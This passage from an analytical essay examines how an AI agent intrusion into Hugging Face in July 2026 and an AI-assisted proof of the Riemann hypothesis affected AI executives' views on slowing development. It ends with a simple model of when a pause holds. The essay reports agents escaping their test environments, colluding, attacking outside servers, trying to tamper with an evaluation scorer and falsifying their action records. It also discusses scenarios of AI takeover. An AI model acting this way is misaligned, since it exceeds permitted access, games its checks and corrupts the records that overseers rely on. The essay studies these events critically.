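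AI also lacks an affordable substitute. DuPont could plan to replace CFCs with other chemicals, but no developer has a way to build equally capable models that is known to be safe. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have little other business to fall back on. Google and Meta are closer to DuPont in this respect because they earn most of their money from advertising, although they have also invested heavily in AI.

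Finally, the treaty restrained rivals. The OECD notes that CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released, so no country could protect the ozone layer alone. DuPont's support for the Protocol depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from it. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. If staying out saved a country $50 million a year, but each member that closed its market cost it $5 million a year, the country would do better by joining once there were more than ten members, even if its government still doubted the science.

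AI developers have no agreement like the Montreal Protocol. The advanced chips they need might serve as a basis for one, since few companies can make them. But trade rules would be harder to enforce for AI than for CFCs, because anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can send it across a border over the internet.

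## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and who changed position

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. This was a warning shot, a real incident that does limited harm but suggests much greater harm is possible. Every developer could read about it within days. The calls for a slowdown, and Zuckerberg's dissent, came two months later.

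### What the agents did

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline. It had left off many of the safeguards that protect its released products because it wanted to know what the models could do, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 8 July some agents that were stuck on their tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. They reached the internet and over the next few days attacked outside companies in search of anything that would help them pass. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine.

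Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. One of its teams had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI now says some of these early signals should have led it to act sooner.

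In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real-world systems during tests before release. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry. These disclosures made the intrusion stronger evidence about AI in general, because it became harder for a rival to attribute it to one company's carelessness.

### What the investigators found about motive

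On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident, and METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

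In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating had spoiled METR's measurements a month earlier, accounted for roughly 5% of it.

The most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Within four hours they had found a way to work out the answer to any ExploitGym task. But they had read the research paper that describes the evaluation, and took it to mean that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had made the natural guess that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

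The effort gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer. The effort also began with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack.

Two kinds of behaviour alarmed the investigators more than the theft of data. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, risking failure on their tasks, to gather information for the others. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that misreported what an agent had done, although the ones the investigators saw were small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but people investigating an incident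 rely on the same records.

Some agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and left without taking part. Others objected to particular tactics, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their attack on OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned remedies. They took no payment. Greenblatt called OpenAI's release of the transcripts an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to the "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American investigators have after a plane crash.

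### Who moved, and what they said moved them

The table compares what six executives had said before the intrusion with what they said by late September.

| Executive | Before the intrusion | By late September 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 25% risk of things going very badly; thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense | wants developers to slow down | AI now speeds up AI research; the intrusion |
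| Altman | signed the 2023 statement on extinction; criticised the call for a six-month halt | "we need to pace the frontier" | refers to weeks of discussion inside OpenAI |
| Musk | 10–20% risk; backed the six-month halt | "Dario is right" | none |
| Hassabis | "non-negligible" risk; saw no case for a pause in 2025 | Amodei's essay points the right way, with details to work out | none |
| Zuckerberg | no estimate | each company should act on its own | liability and competition |
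| Huang | thought that warnings of an AI apocalypse would backfire | 0% chance of the world ending in 2030 | existing law is enough |

Amodei gave the fullest account. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. His second was the intrusion, which he granted was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he thought a group of more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

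He saw no use in a pause in 2023 partly because the models of the time were incapable of significant deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers had little of this behaviour to study. The intrusion gave them a great deal of it. OpenAI traced the agents' conduct to patterns such as cheating for reward and persistence at impossible tasks, and began designing training to correct them. The incident could therefore raise estimates of both the danger and how much researchers would achieve with extra time.

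OpenAI changed its position in stages. In late July it said that the world might need to control the pace of AI development "at some point in the future". On 26 August it called the intrusion a warning shot and spoke of slowing its own progress when safety required it. On 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay, Altman agreed that the world already needed to control the pace. He also promised regular public reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by OpenAI's models, according to TimesLIVE. The intrusion was probably a large part of the reason for the change, but OpenAI was also preparing to release Astra, a model it thought might have critical hacking abilities.

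The endorsements from Musk and Hassabis are much weaker evidence of changed beliefs, because neither man gave a new risk estimate. Musk had favoured a halt in 2023, so he may just have been agreeing with a rival who had adopted his earlier view. Hassabis's position had changed more, since he said in 2025 that the systems then available didn't justify a pause, but he did not say whether the intrusion, the faster pace of research or something else had persuaded him.

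### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, staff at the companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By 28 July the list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's saved copy, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026). Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62.

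The signatories were a small, self-selected part of each workforce. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* relays a count of 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, based on employee totals from LinkedIn. But they included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies.

People with very different views of the danger signed the letter. One Anthropic employee wrote that current progress was not yet dangerous, and a data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes the most likely. Another Anthropic employee said it was "insane and suicidal" for the industry to aim to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks extinction very likely, complained that the opening sentence hid a disagreement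 between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others who put it above 90%. People did not need similar risk estimates to agree on preparing a remedy.

Some signatories hoped to change what people at rival companies knew about one another. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at every company, in China and America, could see that the others also wanted to slow down. Like the 2023 statement on extinction, the letter publicly listed its supporters but not their risk estimates.

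Meta's signatures also show a disagreement inside the company. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its AI division, wrote that AI would soon bring "unprecedented social and safety risks", but seven weeks later Zuckerberg argued against a coordinated slowdown. Evidence that persuades a developer's scientists may therefore not change what the developer does unless it also persuades the person in charge.

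### Zuckerberg's and Huang's arguments

Zuckerberg argued that the market already rewards safety, in a post quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He wrote that customers won't want agents that fail to do what they ask, so a company that neglects alignment will lose business, and that companies also face "significant" liability if their models cause harm. As proof, he said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent to strengthen security without asking competitors to do the same. He added that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas and that other companies could too. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that he also said Meta had committed most of its computing power to products rather than to AI that improves itself.

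The aftermath of the intrusion partly supports him. OpenAI tightened its safeguards, moved staff to safety work and accepted costly delays before any law or agreement required it. The versions of its models that customers used were also much better protected than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, as one would expect if commercial pressure makes products safer.

But the model responsible for most of the attack was for internal research only, and OpenAI never planned to release it, so customers could not have avoided it by choosing a competitor. A company may protect its products well because buyers demand it and still take risks in its laboratories, where buyers cannot see them.

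Liability has a different limit, which is that a developer can't pay more than it has. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $200 billion before going bankrupt, the expected damage is $10 billion but the developer's expected bill is at most $2 billion. Liability alone would give the developer no reason to spend more than $2 billion on preventing the accident, even though spending up to $10 billion would be worthwhile for society as a whole. The gap would be small for an incident like the one at Hugging Face and enormous for the internet-wide attack that Amodei described, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

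Thomas notes that weeks earlier Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, without admitting wrongdoing. A settlement that large gives companies a strong reason to be careful, but it came many years after the products did.

Huang's company sells chips to the developers, so he cannot continue or pause a leading model himself. His position matters because he has influence with the Trump administration. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) quoted him calling the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". He had already argued in the spring that such predictions would backfire, though he accepted that the people making them meant well, as Ma (2026) reported. In September he told CBS News that there was a 0% chance that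 the world would end in 2030, and that existing liability and cybersecurity laws should come before any new regulation.

Huang's estimate of a 0% chance that humanity would end in 2030 is compatible with Amodei's main warning of a hugely expensive attack on the internet by the autumn of 2027.

Huang also questioned the motives behind the alarm, saying at a Goldman Sachs conference that the cybersecurity industry was talking about threats because it was about to launch products (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). That may explain some of the publicity, but not the intrusion itself. Hugging Face, the victim, reported the attack five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and OpenAI then lost weeks of work because of the episode. Huang has a commercial interest too, since a slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

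### Disagreement about the danger and about the remedy

Huang clearly thinks the danger is smaller than Amodei does. Zuckerberg gives no estimate, so it is unclear whether he does too. He said labs should train models at a pace that allows safety, and Amodei agrees, but the two disagree about whether a company will keep to that pace while its competitors go faster.

Huang and Zuckerberg nevertheless propose similar remedies. At a conference on 15 September, Huang said that a company with an unsafe product should pause and fix it, and that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". Amodei said at the same event that when one company has an accident, the others should examine their own records instead of blaming that company, as carmakers ought to do.

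Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, took the danger very seriously but worried about a different cause. He wrote that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity would be harder than any challenge people have faced. He was most concerned about Anthropic's practice of training Claude on ideas about consciousness and its own welfare, because he thought a model that believed it had rights might be impossible to control. He wanted companies to remove such speculation from training documents.

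Eric Xu of Huawei thought Chinese developers should keep building more powerful models while weighing the risks. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Evidence from one American company, interpreted by another, is unlikely to persuade readers who suspect that motive. They would learn more from a similar incident at a Chinese developer, or from transcripts that their own researchers could examine.

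For someone who already thinks misbehaving agents are dangerous, another incident may add little to the case for coordination. Zuckerberg would have a stronger reason to change his mind if companies repeatedly recognised a risk and took it anyway because they feared falling behind. An incident could also cast doubt on his remedy if it caused damage that the developer could not pay for.

### Dangerous aims or failed containment

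How someone interpreted the intrusion also affected which remedy made sense. If the agents had learned dangerous aims, stronger containment would only postpone the problem, and researchers would need time to change how they train models. If OpenAI had mainly failed to contain agents that were trying too hard to pass a test, each company could fix its own test environments without slowing development.

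Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, leaned towards the milder view. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. A reader replying to Cotra's essay on the investigation argued similarly that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer can all be useful steps for a system trying very hard to finish a task, so talk of "rogue agency" may be unnecessary. Another reader asked why OpenAI hadn't simply disconnected the computers from the internet.

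Fortune's July article ran this account under a heading stating that the AI had not known it was hacking. The transcripts OpenAI released in August show that this was wrong for at least some agents. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it wanted a solution. A second stopped because of similar doubts, then resumed when another agent told it to go ahead.

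OpenAI accepted both explanations. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. The table shows what one would expect if each explanation alone were true.

| Observation | If the agents had dangerous aims | If containment was the main problem | What OpenAI and the investigators reported |
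|---|---|---|---|
| What agents do once they have the answer | keep seeking access | stop | most continued, but they believed the scorer would reject their answer |
| Work that doesn't help the agent's own task | common | rare | often helped other agents for no benefit of their own |
| Attempts to deceive people | common | rare | rare |
| The same evaluation with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software | little change | large fall | the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold |
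| Solvable tasks and an easy way to give up | attacks continue | attacks nearly stop | no result |

The evidence is mixed. The agents' willingness to help one another is hard to explain as an effort to pass their own tests, but the rarity of deception and the hundredfold fall favour the milder account. The fall is ambiguous, though, because the usual instructions change both how a model behaves and what it can reach.

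Even a hundredfold reduction might be too little, because in July a single agent devised a method of attack that hundreds of others were using within hours. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack. If that share had been a hundred times smaller, about 7 agents in 1,200 would still have joined, although OpenAI measured the reduction in a different quantity.

The missing result in the last row would be the most informative. OpenAI could run the same research model in a simulated network, giving it tasks it could solve and permission to stop when it got stuck. If the agents still gathered passwords and access they did not need, the explanation based on impossible tasks would fail. If nearly all of them stayed within bounds, a developer could reasonably blame the set-up. The test's one serious weakness is that a model might behave better if it recognised the simulation.

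Researchers could also look for the origin of the behaviour. OpenAI found that complicated cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced it. Unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. This suggests a learned tendency that could reappear in other settings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to establish whether particular training runs caused the misconduct, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. It says this could take months and would require deep access. The three investigators could not do it in August because the relevant training came before the week OpenAI let them study.

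The containment explanation offers limited reassurance. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI had tested, so later, more capable agents may defeat stronger barriers. OpenAI also expects models from other developers, including ones that anyone can download, to have comparable abilities soon, and then the least careful user's containment would matter as much as OpenAI's.

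### Changed beliefs, or an occasion to speak

Every head of a large developer who backed Amodei's call had expressed concern about AI before July. Huang dismissed the danger both before and after the intrusion. No prominent sceptic among the executives announced that the intrusion had changed their mind. If it had been strong evidence for people of every opinion, at least some of the optimists should have become more concerned.

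The employees' letter also gives little evidence that the intrusion changed positions. Its joint statement does not mention the intrusion, although OpenAI had revealed its role only a week earlier. Of the 70 people who attached public comments by 28 July, only one, a data engineer at Meta, named it as a reason. Most wrote about the speed of progress, competition or automated research. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited its own research on AI improving itself, published the month before. Organising more than a thousand signatures takes time, so much of the work may have come before OpenAI's disclosure.

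But some people who were already worried did change their views. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had got wrong before she joined the investigation, including the number of agents, their reasons and their efforts to alter records. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to AI taking over, by a route that began with control of an AI company. She expected that within six months agents would probably be able to run secretly inside such a company for a long time. The 50% figure is not a risk estimate, and she did not give one. Her account does show that the details mattered, because she already knew about the intrusion when she read the transcripts and still found them shocking.

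Mowshowitz said that until the intrusion he had thought it premature to force companies to slow down. Afterwards he thought that OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe problems, and that other developers should check whether they had to do the same.

Amodei's change falls between these cases. In July he signed a letter that asked only for the means to slow down, and in September he called for a slowdown. METR's findings came out in between, and he cited them in describing the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". But his other reason was the faster pace of AI research, which was developing over the same weeks, and he doesn't say in his essay how much each reason mattered.

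A developer with a 25% risk estimate was already far above the illustrative 5% threshold for a pause, so more evidence of danger could do little to change its decision. It had held back for other reasons, including doubts about what a slowdown would achieve and whether rivals would join. A public incident can reduce the doubt about rivals even if it changes nobody's risk estimate, because each company knows the others have seen it and has an obvious reason to raise the subject. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's proposal within hours, which suggests they had been close to saying something similar.

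People also learned from one another's statements. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of how AI might develop, revised his published probabilities after the employees' letter appeared and became more optimistic that humanity would make wise choices. His main reason was the letter, because it showed that so many people inside the companies wanted the option of slowing down. He also cited other evidence from the previous two months.

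The wider public seems to have learned mostly what insiders already thought. In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that followed as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss a 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe. Coxon was already worried in July, when he signed the employees' letter.

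A survey could measure the change much better than these statements can, but nobody appears to have asked the same experts or employees for risk estimates before and after the intrusion. Such a survey would have to ask the same people, including sceptics, identical questions, and ask separately about the danger and the value of a slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute is well placed to do this because it already has the 2023 answers of its sceptical and concerned participants. The results would still reflect faster AI research as well as the intrusion, but researchers could partly separate the two by asking each person what they would have estimated if the agents had never left their test environment.

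## The Riemann proof of November 2026 and the warning from Meta's AI chief

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Two days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned publicly that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. Meta had declined in September to join the calls for a slowdown, and was the one large American developer that the Hugging Face intrusion had not persuaded. There had been no accident, and a rival's success had apparently alarmed Wang.

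### What Alpöge released and who checked it

The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Nobody can predict exactly where the next prime will fall, but a formula by Carl Friedrich Gauss estimates how many there are up to any given size. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that the formula gives about 78,627 primes up to one million, while the true number is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function that encodes the primes and proposed that all its zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes always stays close to the estimate. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that depend on his being right.

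Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code instead of a paper. The code is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He had worked with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). The code also proves a broader version of the hypothesis that covers a family of related functions.

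A computer check of this kind can mislead mainly because the code proves something other than the intended theorem or because the checking software has a flaw. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared a day after the release, addressed both problems. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several checking programs, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs have themselves been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof.

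Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed separately that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

Some news reports lagged behind these checks. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, wrote on 23 November that nobody had checked Alpöge's work, two days after the Lean and Mathlib communities had declared "full confidence" in it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* still called it unverified. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version also passed independent computer checks. By 1 December nobody had documented a fundamental error, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

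Computers had checked the proof much more thoroughly than people understood it. Alpöge said his ordinary-language version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that the figure was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length as 60,000 pages. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the main argument in 15 steps, and on 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account. Two much longer expositions, both written with a lot of help from AI, had not been fully and independently reviewed by people.

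The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

### Wang's argument

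Wang heads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the company's leading models. He began by writing that the Riemann hypothesis might be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised, and that building the atomic bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison.

He then compared the proof with an earlier surprise in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began solving the hardest questions in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), Wang considered those questions harder than anything most engineers and business people face at work. Yet models still couldn't do those people's jobs, because they lacked specialised knowledge, context and practical skill. Two years of progress on these weaknesses made them good at coding, hacking and working without supervision.

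Wang wrote that the remaining gaps between AI and the best people in every field were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and "no longer intelligence". He considered AI research "much less intellectually demanding" than the Riemann hypothesis, so he expected models to be able to automate all of it and then improve themselves.

Finally, he found it "hard to imagine" that humanity could control "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems keep building better successors, or a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people. He criticised industry colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. He thought a good future was possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

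The step from the proof to automated AI research is the weakest. A model can use a checking program to find out whether a proof is valid, but testing a new training method may take weeks of computing. Wang lists experimentation among the remaining gaps, and if it stays slow, even brilliant models might improve themselves slowly. The warning about control applies only to self-improvement left "fully unconstrained", so an executive who never planned that can agree with it and carry on as before.

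*'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang's post reached more than 8 million views in half a day. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for President Obama, called on elected officials to stop the leading labs. Wang replied on 23 November that leaders of other labs had already said much of this, and that his own point was that "this path is not inevitable". He was proud that he and Zuckerberg had delayed the launch of Muse for months and that Meta had signed the White House accord. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, he added that Zuckerberg wanted every lab to use the vast majority of its computing power for serving people and customers rather than for AI that improves itself.

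### What changed at Meta

Wang's essay sounded very different from Zuckerberg's recent writing. In an August essay, quoted by Giella, Zuckerberg was surprised that other AI developers' public discussion was so "filled with doom". He thought the best path was "delivering superintelligence to everyone", which he expected would keep power balanced between people. That doesn't answer Wang's worry, because giving everyone access to a system nobody can control would not make it controllable.

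Wang and Zuckerberg were close on policy. Wang did not ask for a pause, a coordinated slowdown or a new law. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he also didn't say whether Meta was on the default path. His follow-up relied on the Muse delay and the use of computing power, which Zuckerberg had both cited in September when he argued that each company should look after its own safety.

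Meta took all these steps before the proof appeared, so none of them can be a response to it. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reported the delay on 16 September, and Meta signed the accord on 29 September.

Zuckerberg proposes to limit the share of computing power that goes to self-improving AI, not the amount, so the amount could still grow with Meta's budget. Lichtenberg reports that Meta raised the lower end of its forecast for capital spending in 2026 from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October. If a tenth of that larger sum paid for work on self-improvement, it would be $13.5 billion. The limit would also be less restrictive for Meta than for rivals that put more of their computing power into automated research.

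On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again called for limits or shared rules. The round-up that Ya Libnan reposted doesn't list Meta among the speakers, and by the end of that month neither Meta nor Zuckerberg had publicly endorsed a coordinated slowdown.

Wang's own beliefs may not have changed much either. In March 2025, while he still ran the data company Scale AI, he co-wrote a paper on superintelligence and national security with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The three already warned that people could lose control of AI that automates AI research. The proof seems to have affected his sense of urgency more, since he wrote that humanity's actions over the next year would have great consequences. He gave no probability in the essay, so readers can't tell how much the proof changed his risk estimate.

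Even a large change in Wang's estimate would not by itself have changed Meta's behaviour, because a company's decision depends on whoever has the final say, what the company would lose by stopping and what it expects its rivals to do. If Wang put the risk at 30% and Zuckerberg at 1%, Meta would act on Zuckerberg's estimate.

DuPont's chairman changed course within days of the ozone panel's report, though his company had little to lose. At Meta, Wang warned of the dangers, as the AI division's chief scientist had in July, but Zuckerberg made no comparable change.

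### Why a proof is harder to dismiss than an incident

Maier (2026) observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Anthropic also had an interest in good news, because it made its stock-market debut in the same week. But sceptics did not have to trust Alpöge or his employer, because anyone with a powerful enough computer could download the files and run the checks. Each developer knew that its rivals could do the same, so the result came close to being common knowledge.

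The evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion was less open because OpenAI limited what the investigators could study. People who accepted the investigators' findings still disagreed about the cause. Zuckerberg could accept every fact about the intrusion and treat it as a matter for each company to fix.

A model also cannot fake a proof that several independent programs accept, though it might fake good behaviour in a safety test that it recognises. A demonstrated ability is therefore a minimum estimate of what a model can do, while a safety test may overestimate how well it behaves.

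Outsiders could check the theorem but not how Alpöge and Claude divided the work, which matters more to Wang's argument. Nobody outside Anthropic could rerun the internal model or count its failed attempts. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Steven Strogatz of Cornell, who thought Alpöge had clearly played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore and compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge said that Claude outpaced him near the end.

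People who accepted the proof also drew different lessons from it. The day before Wang's warning, Elon Musk called the proof another "mind-blowing thing achieved by super intelligence".

### Proving a conjecture and inventing a theory

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, is among those who object that proving a stated conjecture is not the same as inventing new theory. Riemann stated his conjecture in 1859, which gave later mathematicians a clear standard for success. His geometry of curved spaces, which Einstein later used in general relativity, was a different kind of achievement because no one had already stated it as a conjecture to prove. An AI system could be excellent at proving conjectures and poor at inventing theory.

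*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The mathematician Terence Tao had argued that summer that his field should care less about who proves a result first and more about explaining it well.

It is also unclear how far the problem was beyond people working without AI. On the same day as Alpöge, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof that he had worked on without AI for almost 12 years. His former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, called it credible and without major gaps, although other mathematicians have raised questions. If it holds, one person could reach the result in about 12 years, compared with about six weeks for Alpöge and Claude.

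Wilson's objection is stronger against Wang's claim that AI will surpass people in every field than against his claim about AI research. Much AI research already has a stated target, such as lower perplexity on a fixed body of text, and a model that is good at reaching stated targets could make models more capable without inventing new theory. Alignment researchers have nothing like a Lean checker to verify that a model will behave as people intend. The proof is therefore better evidence that AI will speed up capability work than that it will speed up safety work, and the danger grows if capability gets ahead of safety.

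### Which optimists a capability result can move

Whether such a result changes a developer's risk estimate depends on why the estimate was low. Suppose the only route to catastrophe is AI that automates AI research. The risk estimate is then the chance of automation multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if automation happens. In the table, developer A doubts that AI will become so capable, and developer B expects it to but thinks people can control it. Both agree that the proof has a likelihood ratio of about 12.7 for automation. (All the figures are invented.)

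| | Chance of automation before the proof | Chance after the proof | Chance of catastrophe if automation happens | Risk estimate before | Risk estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 5% | 40% | 20% | 1% | 8% |
| Developer B | 60% | 95% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.48% |

Developer A's risk estimate rises above the illustrative 5% threshold for a pause, although no AI system has misbehaved. Developer B's estimate barely changes, and even certainty that AI will automate research would raise it only to 0.5%.

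The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study expected to react like B. They had little doubt about AI's eventual ability, so learning that it had solved novel mathematical problems, as the Riemann proof seems to show, would barely have raised their risk estimates.

Zuckerberg also resembles developer B more than A. In August, three months before the proof, he wrote that superintelligence would be "among the most important technologies in history", and his company's spending is consistent with that belief. He would learn little from another proof because he already expects such results. He would have more reason to reconsider if a well-run company could not keep control of its model even with its safeguards working as designed.

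## When agreement about risk would make a pause hold

A pause holds if no participating developer expects to gain by leaving it. A higher risk estimate makes a developer more willing to pause, but its decision also depends on what it would gain by continuing and what it expects its rivals to do.

### Joining a pause and staying in it

Let r be the risk that a developer thinks a general pause would remove, L its loss in a catastrophe, and G its gain if everybody continues instead. It prefers a general pause if

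r × L > G

Call this the joining condition. A developer that has joined can still leave while the others stay. Let d be the risk it would add by continuing alone, and H the value of the lead it would build. It stays only if

d × L > H

Call this the staying condition.

Suppose three developers each think they would lose 20 times as much in a catastrophe as they would gain by continuing. The joining condition then requires r to exceed 1/20, or 5%, the illustrative threshold used so far. Suppose also that a pause would remove the whole danger, so that each developer's r equals its own risk estimate.

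| Risk estimate (r) | r × L, in units of G | Joins? | Likelihood ratio needed to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3.0 | yes | none |
| 5.5% | 1.1 | yes, narrowly | none |
| 0.5% | 0.1 | no | about 10.5 |

The third developer would be harder to persuade if it were behind its rivals, because a pause would take away its chance to catch up. If that doubles G, its threshold rises to 10% and the likelihood ratio it needs rises to about 22.

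The developer at 5.5% could easily leave again. A mildly reassuring finding with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 would take its estimate just below 5%, so a pause that depended on that developer could collapse over a finding nobody else thought important.

Reducing G can do as much as raising r. If G fell to a tenth of its value, the threshold would fall to 0.5%, and the third developer would be on the verge of joining without changing its view of AI risk. Much of G depends on timing. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball as saying that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period if rivals keep releasing models, but the delay costs much less if they all stop, because existing models then stay near the frontier for longer.

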